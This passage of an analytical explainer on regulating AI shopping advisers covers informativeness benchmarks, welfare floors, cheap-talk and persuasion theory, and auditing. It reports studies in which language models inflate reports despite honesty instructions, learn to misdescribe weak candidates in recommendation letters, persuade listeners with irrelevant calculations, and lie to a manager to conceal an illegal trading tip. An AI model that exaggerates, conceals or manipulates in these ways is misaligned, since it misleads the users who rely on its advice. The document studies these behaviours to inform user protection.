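A regulator might want to impose several of these constraints at once, such as an informativeness requirement for users in general and a welfare floor for a vulnerable group. Sometimes any adviser that meets the first constraint already meets the second, so the second adds nothing. In other cases, no adviser can meet both.

### Which constraints follow from others?

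For a Bayesian user who reads without effort and has no other source of information, full disclosure is the strongest constraint. It meets every benchmark that the adviser's knowledge allows, and no other signal gives the user a higher expected payoff. An adviser that matches a benchmark gives the user at least the benchmark's value in every decision, so if the adviser has to match an 80% accurate review, a floor of 0.80 for the original shopper is redundant.

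Neither matching a benchmark nor being user-optimal implies the other. A signal can match the benchmark of an 80% accurate review even though another signal would serve the shopper better. "Skip it" can be the best signal for a user without matching the benchmark of a battery test.

| An adviser that meets | also meets | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Any benchmark | The benchmark contains nothing the adviser doesn't know |
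| Full disclosure | The user-optimal rule, for every goal | Users are Bayesian and reading is free |
| A benchmark | A floor at the benchmark's value, for every goal | Users are Bayesian and reading is free |
| The user-optimal rule for one goal | Any achievable floor for that goal | Both rules measure payoff in the same way |
| A floor at the benchmark's value, for every goal | The benchmark | Users are Bayesian and reading is free |
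| The user-optimal rule for every goal at once | Full disclosure | Users are Bayesian and reading is free |

### When does a welfare floor become an informativeness requirement?

The last two rows of the table follow from Blackwell's theorem. Suppose a regulator sets a floor for every possible user, whatever their goals, at the payoff that user would get from the benchmark. An adviser meets all of these floors only if the benchmark is a garbling of its signal, so the rule imposes an informativeness requirement even if it mentions only welfare.

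Bertschinger and Rauh show that the regulator only has to consider decisions with no more options than the benchmark has messages. A review that is either good or bad has two messages, so buy-or-skip decisions are enough. If the only states are "suitable" and "unsuitable", users facing these decisions differ only in how sure they need to be that the product is suitable before buying.

For example, suppose the adviser has to match the 80% accurate review but merges its stronger and weaker recommendations into a single "Buy it". The product suits the user with probability 0.3, and buying is worth the user's probability that it is suitable minus their threshold. The two signals then give these expected payoffs:

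| User's threshold | 80% accurate review | Merged recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.126 | 0.150 |
| 0.4 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0 |

The merged recommendation meets the floor if the regulator knows that the user's threshold is 0.5, but not if the floor has to hold for every threshold, because a user whose threshold is 0.6 would rather have the review.

The difference is larger for a floor that guarantees a share $s$ of the gain from full disclosure. Write $V_0$ for the user's payoff under silence. The floor is

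$$V_0+s\,(V_{\text{full}}-V_0)=s\,V_{\text{full}}+(1-s)\,V_0,$$

which is exactly what the user would get from an adviser that discloses everything with probability $s$ and otherwise says nothing. If the floor has to hold for every goal, that half-silent adviser becomes the benchmark. Noise can't turn an ambiguous message into a conclusive one, so the adviser can match this benchmark only if, in every state, it reveals the state completely at least a share $s$ of the time.

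With $s=0.5$ and one known goal, the shopping adviser could recommend every suitable product and 21% of the unsuitable ones. It would never prove that any product was suitable, so a user who needed to be 90% sure would gain nothing. To meet the floor for every goal, it could reveal the truth about half of all products and use its sales-maximising signal for the rest. If all its customers are like the original shopper, it still sells 0.45 and still leaves them with 0.85, so protecting other kinds of user doesn't reduce its sales, though it requires one extra message.

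That is the drawback when the adviser knows only suitability. If the state includes thirty attributes of a laptop, a half share for every goal requires the adviser to recite all thirty in at least half of all conversations. A floor for one known goal lets the adviser omit attributes that don't affect that goal. This allows short answers but also permits the selective recommendations in the 21%.

A regulator can also choose a requirement in between. One based on the Lehmann order, as Cheng and Kim describe it, amounts to a floor for all people who agree on which laptops are better and differ only in how much that matters to them.

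### When can't an adviser meet two constraints at once?

A benchmark can conflict with a limit on length. Suppose the adviser's evidence puts the probability that a laptop will suit the user at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and treat these three forecasts as the states. The benchmark reports which forecast applies, but the adviser may say only "Buy" or "Skip". The adviser's matrix $A$ has two columns, so any garbling $AM$ has rank at most 2. The benchmark's matrix is the three-by-three identity, which has rank 3, so no $M$ can make $AM$ equal to it.

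Aybas and Turkel express the same limit in terms of beliefs, since $k$ messages can lead to at most $k$ posteriors. The conflict arises when the benchmark separates more possibilities than the adviser has messages. A benchmark can have more messages than the adviser without doing this. If the only question is whether a product is suitable, an adviser that knows the answer can match a review with ten grades by saying "suitable" or "unsuitable".

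Anyone who sets a benchmark therefore has to allow enough messages to meet it, and some regulators require a minimum number. According to Aybas and Turkel, certain US banks must use at least seven grades for borrowers who haven't defaulted. Additional messages matter less as their number grows. If payoffs are never negative, moving from $k$ messages to $k+1$ raises the best achievable payoff by at most $2/(k-1)$ of its previous value. Under this bound, a third message could triple the payoff, while an eleventh could add at most 22%.

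Attention costs can also make full disclosure conflict with a limit on the user's error. In the exam example based on the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, a student with an attention cost of 1 had an average squared error of 0.222 under full disclosure, but 0.167 when the teacher revealed only whether each answer was false. A rule that capped the average squared error at 0.2 would therefore forbid full disclosure. It would also conflict with any benchmark that separated all three answers, because matching that benchmark requires full disclosure. The conflict disappears if the rule counts the student's effort as well as their error.

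Even when reading takes no time or effort, a more informative signal can lead to worse decisions if the user doesn't update by Bayes' rule. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example that also works for laptops. Suppose a laptop is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable, and the user gains 20 from buying a suitable one and loses 30 from buying an unsuitable one. The user should buy if the probability that it is suitable is above 0.6. This user under-reacts, moving only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior.

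A two-grade rating should lead to posteriors of 0 and 0.75, with the higher grade twice as common as the lower. After the higher grade, the user's belief reaches only 0.625, but that is still enough for them to buy the laptop. A three-grade rating splits the higher grade into two grades that should lead to posteriors of 0.625 and 0.875, each as common as the lowest grade. After the middle grade, the user's belief reaches only 0.5625, and they wrongly decide not to buy.

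| | Two grades | Three grades |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian user's payoff | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Under-reacting user's payoff | 5.00 | 4.58 |
| What the under-reacting user thinks they get | 0.83 | 1.46 |

The three-grade rating is more informative than the two-grade benchmark, so it meets that benchmark, but it doesn't guarantee this user the benchmark's value. The user wouldn't complain, because by their own estimate the three-grade rating is better.

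Whitmeyer considers updating rules that distort each Bayesian posterior in a fixed way, whatever signal produced it, and proves that Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts in any decision and always helps in some. An informativeness requirement therefore implies a welfare floor only for users who update correctly. Users who under-react still have the silence baseline, because earlier work that Whitmeyer cites shows that they never do worse with information than with none. Users who over-react can do worse with information than with none.

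### What if several users share one message?

A rating on a product page has to serve everyone who sees it. Suppose two users, one with a threshold of 0.5 and the other with a threshold of 0.8, see the same rating of the laptop with three possible forecasts. The rating can only be "Buy" or "Skip".

| Signal | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" at 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.167 | 0 |
| "Buy" at 0.9 only | 0.133 | 0.033 |
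| "Buy" at 0.9 and half the time at 0.6 | 0.150 | 0 |
| A separate message for each forecast | 0.167 | 0.033 |

The first user's best two-message signal is the one in which "Buy" covers both 0.6 and 0.9. It is the only one that gives them 0.167, but it gives the second user nothing. So no two-message signal is best for both, and a user-optimal rule can't select one until someone decides whose payoff counts. An informativeness requirement can't choose between signals that the two users rank in opposite ways either, because, as *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out, such signals are never garblings of each other.

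Each user loses 0.033 under the other's preferred signal, so a rule that maximised the average payoff would select the larger group's preferred signal. Under a rule that protected the worst-off user, the adviser would say "Buy" only at 0.9. If the adviser compromises by saying "Buy" half the time at 0.6, one user does worse than under the first signal and the other does no better. Adding a third message removes the conflict, as does asking each user for their threshold and answering them separately.

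Doval and Smolin (2021), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, give a general method for studying such conflicts. They take the expected payoff of each type of person in a population under every possible signal, which gives the set of all achievable payoff combinations. This set is convex if messages are unlimited. A combination is efficient if no type can gain without another losing. To find the efficient combinations, they give each type a weight and solve an ordinary persuasion problem for a planner who maximises the weighted sum of payoffs.

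If the types are users reading about laptops, and messages are free and unlimited, full disclosure is best for all of them, whatever their goals. In Doval and Smolin's model, by contrast, the information is about the people themselves, and someone else reads it and acts on it.

In one of their examples, a marketplace gives a seller information about its customers, and the seller then sets a price. Two fifths of the customers tend to value the product highly, and the rest tend to value it less. Three of the marketplace's options lead to these payoffs:

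| What the seller learns | High-value customers | Low-value customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Each customer's type | 0 | 0.6 |
| The type of half the high-value customers, with everyone else in one group | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Partial disclosure leaves both groups better off than silence. It also gives high-value customers far more than full disclosure, which lets the seller charge them higher prices. High-value customers can gain even more, but only at the expense of low-value customers. For example, another signal gives high-value customers 0.75 and lowers the payoff of low-value customers to 0.5.

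The silence baseline matters when information goes to a seller, because a customer can't make the seller ignore it the way a shopper can ignore an adviser. In another of Doval and Smolin's examples, consumers want a third party to remain unsure of their type, and any disclosure leaves at least one type worse off than silence. Requiring that each type do at least as well as under silence would then forbid all disclosure and contradict any informativeness requirement owed to the third party. An AI agent that talks to sellers on behalf of many users could easily face this conflict.

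### Could the adviser and the user agree on a signal?

In *Information agreements*, Aköz and Samsonov study parties with different interests who negotiate over what information a decision-maker will receive. If they can't agree, a default signal applies. The decision-maker doesn't take part in the negotiation, but in one application, a regulator representing consumers bargains with a retail platform over privacy rules.

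The shopping adviser could be in similar talks with a regulator that wants to maximise the shopper's payoff. Sales and the shopper's payoff together can't exceed 1.3, so the result depends on the default:

| Default signal | Sales | User's payoff | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Sales-maximising | 0.6 | 0.7 | No |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 1.0 | No |

Both sides prefer some disclosure to silence but may disagree about how much. Aköz and Samsonov discuss two standard ways of predicting or choosing a compromise. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over silence. Here that means full disclosure, and each side gains 0.3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The adviser could gain at most 0.6 and the shopper at most 0.3, and each gets two thirds of that. Sales are then 0.4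 and the shopper's payoff is 0.9, the same as under a floor that guarantees two thirds of the gain from full disclosure.

But if the adviser already uses its sales-maximising signal, it has no reason to agree to anything else. Most commercial advisers are probably closer to this than to silence, so a voluntary agreement is unlikely to give users a better guaranteed minimum outcome unless the operator gets something in return.

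An agreement among advisers can be efficient for them but leave the user worse off than no agreement. In Aköz and Samsonov's election example, the Centrist party is the best choice with probability 0.8, and the Left and Right parties with probability 0.1 each. If Left and Right don't cooperate, the campaign reveals everything and the voter always chooses correctly. If they do cooperate, they appoint an expert who endorses Left or Right whenever that party is best, and also in a quarter of the cases where the Centrist party is best. This raises Left's and Right's expected payoffs from 1.1 to 1.2 each, but the voter now chooses correctly only 80% of the time, no better than if the voter had ignored the campaign and voted Centrist.

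### Does disclosure on request reconcile the constraints?

The most promising way to combine a short answer with full disclosure is to give a recommendation and provide the complete record to anyone who asks. The adviser can then say "Buy" at both 0.6 and 0.9. The user with a threshold of 0.5 would buy in either case, so they have no reason to ask for the record, and they get the full 0.167.

The user with a threshold of 0.8 needs to know which forecast applies. Suppose it costs them 0.01 to look it up. They hear "Buy" two thirds of the time, and half of those times the record shows 0.9 and they gain 0.1. Their expected payoff is

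$$\tfrac23\left(\tfrac12\times0.1-0.01\right)\approx0.027.$$

This is most of the 0.033 they would get if the adviser always stated the probability, and more than the 0 they get from the bare recommendation. Neither user has to read anything that isn't worth their time, and the adviser doesn't need to know their thresholds.

However, this works only if the record is easy to use. Each time the second user hears "Buy", looking up the forecast is worth 0.05 to them, not counting the effort of reading it. If the effort outweighs that gain, for example because the forecast is on page 19, they won't look, and they will get only the value of the bare recommendation, which is 0 for a Bayesian user and −0.033 for an obedient one.

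The record also does not prevent the short answer from being misleading. Suppose the original shopping adviser says "Buy" about every product and puts the truth in the record. Users who read the record get 1.0, and obedient users who don't read it get 0.3. If a fraction $r$ of users read it, the average payoff is $0.3+0.7r$, so at least 57% would have to read it to reach the silence baseline of 0.7.

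Far fewer people seem to check sources in practice. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When a results page included one of Google's AI-written summaries, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The study is observational, so it can't show that the summaries caused the difference, although the difference remained after controlling for query length and form.

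A low click rate isn't necessarily a problem, because many searches are for simple facts and the user with a threshold of 0.5 is right not to read further. But people also check little when they have been asked to judge an answer's accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) gave 12 students that task with nine AI assistants. Even with the assistant whose references attracted the most attention, the students hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including with an assistant whose references were relatively inaccurate. The sample was tiny and the students had nothing at stake, so people choosing a pension might well check more, but they would have to check far more to reach 57%.

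Displaying the record may also influence users by itself. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of showing sources in a conversational search tool with a version that showed none. Only a sidebar of citations increased people's agreement with the claims they were reading about. If a visible list of sources makes an answer more convincing to people who don't open them, an adviser could make a misleading short answer more persuasive by attaching an honest record.

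Any floor or benchmark meant to protect users who read only the short answer has to apply to that answer alone, because it is the only signal they receive. If the short answer fails, the record can't make up for it. The adviser can still help these users by explaining what its recommendation covers. It could add to every "Buy" that anyone who would be put off by a 40% chance of having to return the laptop should check the details. This warning would be the same for every recommended laptop, so it gives no information about any particular one. But the user with a threshold of 0.8 can learn from it that "Buy" may not be meant for them, and if they still don't want to read the record, they can skip the laptop and avoid the loss.

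## How do language models advise when their goal differs from the user's?

How much any of these constraints would protect users depends on how advisers behave without it. The shopping adviser uses the signal that sells the most, but a language model earning a commission might be more candid or less truthful. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this with a game in which theory predicts how much a self-interested adviser can reveal. The models revealed far more than predicted, but their messages overstated the truth.

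### What does theory predict?

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the game in 1982. The state $\omega$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one can think of it as a laptop's quality score. The adviser sees the score and sends a message, and the user then chooses a number $a$. Their payoffs are

$$U_{\text{user}}=-(a-\omega)^2,\qquad U_{\text{adviser}}=-(a-\omega-b)^2.$$

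The user wants to match the score, while the adviser wants them to overshoot it by $b$, the adviser's *bias*. With a bias of 0.12, an adviser that sees a score of 0.40 wants the user to choose 0.52. The game is a form of cheap talk, so the adviser can claim any score.

If users believed every number they heard, the adviser would add $b$ to the score. Users who expected this would subtract $b$, so the adviser would do better by adding $2b$, and so on. This makes exact reports unstable. Reports that give only an interval containing the score can be stable, because the adviser can exaggerate only by naming a higher interval, which may push the user's estimate further above the score than the adviser wants.

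Suppose two neighbouring intervals of lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ meet at $t$. The user responds to each by choosing its midpoint. An adviser that sees a score of exactly $t$ must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal choice $t+b$ has to lie halfway between the midpoints:

$$t+b=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(t-\tfrac{\ell_1}{2}\bigr)+\bigl(t+\tfrac{\ell_2}{2}\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_2=\ell_1+4b.$$

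Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it, where $b$ is the adviser's bias, and $N$ intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven intervals. A bias of 0.12 allows at most two, which meet at 0.26, and the user chooses the midpoint of one, either 0.13 or 0.63. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser can't credibly tell the user anything.

### How much did the models reveal?

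Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as advisers. They began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, and later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. In each prompt, they gave the model the score, the bias and its payoff rule, and asked for one short message. They used five biases, from 0 to 0.12, and 200 scores for each combination of model, bias and prompt.

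One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Two others, described below, gave hints about the equilibrium. The logs contain 39,569 calls. Llama-3.3-70B broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls, so the pooled results exclude it.

The researchers used mutual information to measure how much the messages revealed. They scaled it so that 1 means full disclosure and 0 means the messages reveal nothing. The equilibrium figures are for the most informative equilibrium.

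| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full disclosure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, which matches the theory, but they always stayed close to full disclosure. People in laboratory versions of the game also often reveal more than they would in equilibrium.

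The models hardly ever named intervals without a hint. They typically sent the score plus the bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12, given a score of 0.40, would send "0.52". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

Telling models that honest communication was important did almost nothing to stop them from exaggerating. About a third of those reports came from models given this instruction, so nearly all of these must have been inflated as well.

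### Does a predictable exaggeration harm the user?

A rule against false statements would forbid "0.52" as a statement about the score, because it is false. One could also read the bare number as a suggestion about what to choose, which would be self-serving but not false. A user who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the score, so for that user, always adding the bias amounts to full disclosure and meets any informativeness requirement. Sobel's buyers fully discount exaggeration in a similar way.

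A literal reader, who takes the number at face value, is off by $b$ every time and loses $b^2$. With a bias of 0.12, the losses in squared error are as follows (ignoring scores above 0.88, where the adviser's number would exceed 1):

| Adviser's message | User | User's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chooses 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |
| Which of two intervals | Chooses the midpoint | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
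| Score plus 0.12 | Subtracts 0.12 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Score plus 0.12 | Believes it | 0.0144 | 0 |

Even the literal reader loses about a sixth as much as they would under silence, and less than half as much as a sophisticated user loses in equilibrium. A welfare floor at the silence baseline would therefore allow these messages, but a user-optimal rule designed for literal readers would not, because reporting the true score would leave them with no loss.

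Users between these two extremes also lose little. For example, someone who knows that the adviser exaggerates but misjudges the bias by 0.05 loses only 0.0025. Literal readers are still worth protecting, because people can be too trusting even when they have been warned. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites research in which receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives.

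The small losses depend on the experiment's small biases and on its payoffs. If models kept adding the bias however large it was, a literal reader would do worse than with no advice once the bias passed about 0.33, given that the user can't choose a number above 1. Squared error also barely penalizes small mistakes. If the user instead had to buy laptops that score at least 0.5 and skip the rest, a bias of 0.12 would make the literal reader buy every laptop that scores between 0.38 and 0.5, and so decide wrongly on about 12% of all laptops.

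The adviser's losses make it hard to credit the models with honesty. If the user takes the advice literally, the adviser does best by adding the bias, because the user then does exactly what the adviser wants. If the user subtracts the bias, the adviser loses 0.0144, but it would have lost 0.0496 by naming intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness wouldn't have helped the adviser in either case.

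### What happened when models knew about the equilibrium?

To test whether the models were candid only because they were unfamiliar with the theory, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium divides the scores into, but not where the boundaries lie.

The reasoning models could often work out or remember the rest. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The other four models almost never did.

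The hint usually made things worse for both sides. Across the 32 combinations of model and bias, it made the messages less informative in 30 and increased the adviser's own loss in 29. Adding a sentence about honesty had almost no effect in this game, but a sentence or two about strategy made a capable adviser much vaguer.

It isn't clear how much strategic reasoning this took. The formula for the boundaries is standard and probably appears in the models' training data. In a control condition, the researchers told the models there were two more intervals than can exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction in 9% to 35% of its messages and named an interval from the true equilibrium. Every other model did this at most 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 mostly accepted the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have been following instructions all along.

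The researchers almost missed the reasoning models' success because their software took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from that number to the score. This worked when the messages were plain numbers. After the hint, one message might be "Interval 7" and another might give the range from 0.51 to 0.74. The software recorded these as 7 and 0.51 and put both on the same scale.

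At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the software reported only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. The researchers then decoded each format separately, using the midpoint for a stated range and the average score for a label. The corrected figures were six intervals and 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also added a check that looks for a correct interval in the text without any fitting.

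They found a second error: the formula that counted the intervals penalised extra ones so heavily that it could never give a count above two. A third method, which relied on numerical summaries of each message's meaning, made near-full disclosure look uninformative, because such summaries don't preserve the values of numbers in the message.

These errors matter for an informativeness requirement because how much a message reveals depends on who reads it. A user who is told "Interval 7" without knowing its boundaries is in much the same position as the faulty software. An adviser could technically comply with the requirement by using a code that its users can't interpret.

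### Can models learn to persuade?

Other researchers have tried to make models persuasive, using the theory of Bayesian persuasion. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play both sides of several games, including one in which a professor writes recommendation letters to an employer. A third of the students are strong, and the employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. The professor wants every student hired. The professor does best by recommending all the strong students and half of the weak ones, which leaves the employer just willing to hire those recommended.

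Li and colleagues repeatedly searched for better prompts for each model, varying things like tone and level of detail, without retraining either one. To simulate the professor's commitment to a policy, they included that policy in the employer's prompt. The professor learned to describe strong students accurately almost every time and to misdescribe some of the weak ones.

The models had undergone safety training and tended not to hide information, so the researchers had another model score how much each letter concealed, and the professor used the score to revise the letter. Removing this step made little difference. An operator that tests many prompts and keeps the one that sells the most could therefore end up with an adviser that discloses information selectively, without asking for one.

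When the same employer returned for several rounds and could remember earlier letters, the professor first leaned towards honesty, then found that deception worked to its advantage, and finally settled on a fairly low rate of deception because the employer had begun to retaliate. This gives some support to the idea that reputation restrains advisers, but only if the employer finds out which students were weak.

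*Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on 62 persuasion problems with known solutions. Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, gave answers close enough to the theory to be used in the paper's main experiments.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, moved from games to opinions. A persuading model argued for a claim taken from online debates and similar sources, and a listening model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stated its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). These are the average changes across 475 cases:

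| Persuading model | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward for persuading the listener. Training raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38. The model also became more persuasive to two listeners not used in training, so it had learned more than how to exploit one model's weaknesses.

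The listener mattered even more than the persuader. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.23 points but Mistral-7B-Instruct by 1.48. At least some of this movement can't come from Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian who expects one-sided arguments doesn't become more favourable on average. If they always chose the point on the scale nearest to their expected position, rounding could add at most 1 point, half before the conversation and half after it. Gains of 1.27 and 1.48 exceed that. Cheng and You acknowledge that their listeners aren't perfectly rational.

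*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* tested persuaders that describe their own honesty. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller would lie about a bad car, then show the buyer how to calculate that buying is still worthwhile. When the persuader knew the listener's payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 98% of the time with this method and 58% of the time with a simple appeal. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, improved from 51% to 95% after training on about 1,700 successful conversations.

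The success didn't depend only on sound reasoning. In a separate test in which neither side saw the payoffs, the researchers replaced the calculation with a wrong one or an irrelevant one:

| Calculation in the message | Listener that knows the theory | Listener that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Irrelevant to the decision | 75% | 47% |
| Incorrect | 56% | 26% |

The listeners noticed bad arithmetic, but an irrelevant calculation persuaded them almost as well as a correct one. When the researchers tripled the listener's loss from accepting in the bad state, the success rate of the version with calculations fell from 96% to 31%, while that of a version in everyday language, without any calculation, fell only from 58% to 50%. An adviser that explains its policy in everyday language could therefore persuade people to take risks that they would refuse if they did the sums.

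### When do models prefer to conceal something?

In these experiments, the researchers gave the model a reason to persuade. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, studied what makes a model favour concealment. He used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, because he could read their probabilities for each possible answer before the software picked one.

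This distinction matters because software often picks answers at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. When Shkolnikov asked the models about an equipment log, they sometimes gave a false answer even though they had rated the true one as more likely. He argues that such an answer isn't evidence of a preference for deception. But its effect on the user is the same, and a constraint on the adviser's signal would treat it like any other false answer.

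In the main experiment, the model played a trading system that had bought shares after an illegal tip. Its manager then asked whether it had received non-public information before the merger became public. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities the model gave to the concealing answer and the truthful one. The concealing answer was a lie rather than a selection of true facts.

Both models favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, even when the answer had no effect on profits. The difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, but it depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 and 25 points for positively worded questions and only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones. A follow-up experiment couldn't establish whether the models were responding to what the manager might come to believe.

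If advisers behave in the same way, they will be frank about a laptop's faults with users who have already read about them and less frank with users who haven't, even though they need the information most.

The models didn't seem to pursue profit consistently. Telling them to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the profits, but also by 3 and 4 points respectively when concealment forfeited them. This comparison is only exploratory, because the models often failed questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs.

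Telling the models explicitly how to conceal had a larger effect. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that supplied a motive for concealment with one that also told the model to credit public analysis and leave out its source. The added instruction increased concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He hadn't pre-registered this experiment, but the gap remained large when the models reasoned before answering. For these two models, an operator's instructions about what to leave out would probably matter more than its commission alone.

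### How far do these results apply to real advice?

The Crawford–Sobel game leaves little room for the shopping adviser's selective disclosure. The game has only one fact, so an adviser can be vague or inaccurate about it but can't praise a product's battery and leave out its failure rate. The prompt also stated the bias as a number, which a model could add to the score. A real adviser's bias is more likely to come from its training or from an instruction to promote certain brands, so neither the adviser nor the user would have a number to add or subtract.

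The user in that game was a program that had learned to interpret each model's messages from other messages paired with their true scores. Shoppers never get such examples, so the literal reader's loss may be a better guide to how they would fare than the near-perfect information scores.

Many of the persuasion results also come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so these results probably understate what newer models can do. Most of the listeners were small language models. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable, but those people weren't the ones being persuaded. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, 25 AI researchers compared pairs of messages and preferred the Bayesian ones 63% of the time, but this doesn't show how they would have acted on the messages.

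Experiments in which people make real choices give mixed results on whether a language model's advice changes those choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided how much of it to give to a malaria charity. They preferred a language model's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The model was instructed only to discuss the decision and stay on topic. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, by contrast, agents instructed to promote sponsored books did change what people chose. The charity result is therefore weak evidence about advisers that are trying to sell something.

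Hasani Balyani and colleagues suggest next testing models in a setting where being vague helps the model achieve its goal. The original shopping example would be suitable. A model that disclosed everything there would give up half of the sales it could make, which would be much better evidence of honesty than candour when it has nothing to lose.

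## Can anyone check that an adviser complies?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues could measure how much their models revealed because they had chosen every score themselves and recorded every reply. An auditor checking a deployed shopping adviser starts with much less information, and how much more they need depends on the constraint being checked.

### What does an auditor need to know?

Five kinds of information can matter:

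- what the adviser knew about each product when it answered;
- which cases it faces, and how often;
- what its messages mean, so that two wordings of the same recommendation count as one message;
- how users respond to each message;
- what users want.

| The auditor needs | Full disclosure | Benchmark | Welfare floor | User-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
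| The distribution of cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The meaning of messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users' responses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Users' goals | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A search over other signals | No | No | No | Yes |

Full disclosure and the informativeness requirement concern only how the adviser's messages relate to the facts, so the auditor can ignore what users do and want. With a benchmark, the auditor needs to know what the adviser knew to tell withholding from ignorance.

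The distribution of cases matters even though Blackwell's comparison doesn't depend on how common suitable products are. "Suitable" covers many kinds of laptop. An adviser might be frank about cheap ones and evasive about expensive ones, so how informative it is overall depends on the mix of the two.

Checking a welfare floor requires much more information, because the same messages can leave users with very different payoffs depending on how they respond. If the shopping adviser recommends everything, an obedient user gets 0.3, while a Bayesian user ignores the advice and gets 0.7.

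One way to study responses is to simulate users. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) models a seller that can query a simulator to predict how a particular buyer would react to a given policy and message. Buyers either buy or don't, and differ only in how hard they are to persuade, so each result shows whether a buyer is above or below some threshold. Seven well-chosen queries could therefore identify one of 128 buyer types. An auditor could use this method, but so could the adviser, and a simulator trained on past purchases may be wrong about new ones.

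Auditors can avoid most of this work by measuring outcomes. They could give a random half of a group of shoppers access to the adviser and no advice to the rest, then count how many in each half chose correctly. If the true rates were 0.65 with the adviser and 0.70 without, the auditors would need about 670 shoppers in each half for an even chance of detecting the harm at the usual 95% confidence level. They would still have to decide what counts as a correct choice, which depends on what the shoppers want.

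### How hard is it to check that a signal is user-optimal?

Under a user-optimal rule, the auditor has to know both that the adviser gives users 0.9 and whether another feasible signal would give them more.

An auditor can easily check compliance if reading takes no effort and users act on the same goals the auditor uses to judge outcomes. The best signal then identifies the best action in each state, so the auditor can work out that action for each test case and check whether users take it.

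Checking compliance is harder when the user's goal differs from the regulator's. Dughmi and Xu's investor chooses by short-term returns, but a regulator might judge the outcome by long-term returns. The auditor then has to find the signal with the best long-term result among those that a short-term investor would follow. This is mathematically the same problem that a self-interested adviser solves, with long-term returns in place of commission.

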